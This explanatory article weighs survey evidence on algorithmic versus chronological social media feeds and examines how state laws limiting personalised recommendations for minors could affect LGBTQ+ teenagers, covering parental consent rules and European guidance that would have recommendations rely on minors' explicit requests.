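In September 2026, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*.

According to Hutchinson, Meta and other companies often reply that people claim to want feeds without algorithms but use them less. The survey suggests one way both could be true. Suppose 10 people use an app for five hours a day and 90 use it for half an hour. The 10 account for 50 of the 95 hours, so a company that judges feeds by total time gives them more weight than the other 90 combined. Hutchinson also asks whether a fall in use would be bad, since it might be good for the people scrolling less.

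The survey can't show whether heavy users like algorithmic feeds because the feeds suit them or because they have got used to them. It also doesn't establish support for a particular law, since someone who prefers a chronological feed may still want to visit a recommended one. A national average is weak evidence of what a gay teenager with no gay friends would want, and he may use social media heavily because he has few other places to go.

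### Whether minors should get recommendations

Supporters of the state laws, including Letitia James and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, argue that personalised feeds keep children scrolling and damage their mental health. They often rely on a 2023 advisory by Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General. It cited research in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. It also reported that 64% of adolescents were often or sometimes exposed to hateful content.

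This is a serious concern for LGBTQ+ minors, who are among the targets of such content. But teenagers may turn to social media because they are unhappy, so the first figure doesn't show that feeds caused the harm. Neither figure separates recommended posts from posts by classmates. A law that removes only recommendations does little for a boy whose classmates are abusing him.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes both states' laws because it thinks age checks threaten privacy and restrict young people's access to lawful speech. Murthy himself acknowledged in his advisory that social media can support LGBTQ+ young people by connecting them with peers. Sophie Scamps, an Australian member of parliament, made a similar point about the ban on accounts for under-16s. In *Speaking to the strengthening enforcement for social media minimum age bill*, she said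 online communities offer many young people support that may not exist around them. She still argued for regulation through a duty of care, because she considers too many platforms "fundamentally unsafe by design".

The evidence for what recommendations add is weaker than the evidence that online peers matter. It comes largely from interviews, such as those in which TikTok users described finding validation through the For You page. Under the state laws, a teenager could still search for LGBTQ+ creators and follow them to see their posts in her feed, but she would lose the chance to find them before she knew what to search for. That loss might matter much more to a 13-year-old who isn't sure why she feels different than to a 17-year-old who is already out.

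Requiring parental consent for a personalised feed affects some minors more than others. A girl with supportive parents can probably get permission, while a girl whose parents would reject her may not dare to ask, even though she has more need of friends elsewhere. New York's proposed rules reduce the risk that a request would out her. Platforms would need a minor's approval before contacting her parents, and wouldn't have to show them her searches or interests. She would still need their consent to get the feed.

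Lawmakers could allow recommendations but restrict the signals platforms use to make them. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission advised platforms to rely more on what minors explicitly ask to see and less on their behaviour. A teenager could then request videos by LGBTQ+ people without the system inferring her sexuality from how long she paused on one. She would still need to know what to ask for, and to feel safe leaving a record of the request on a phone her parents might check.
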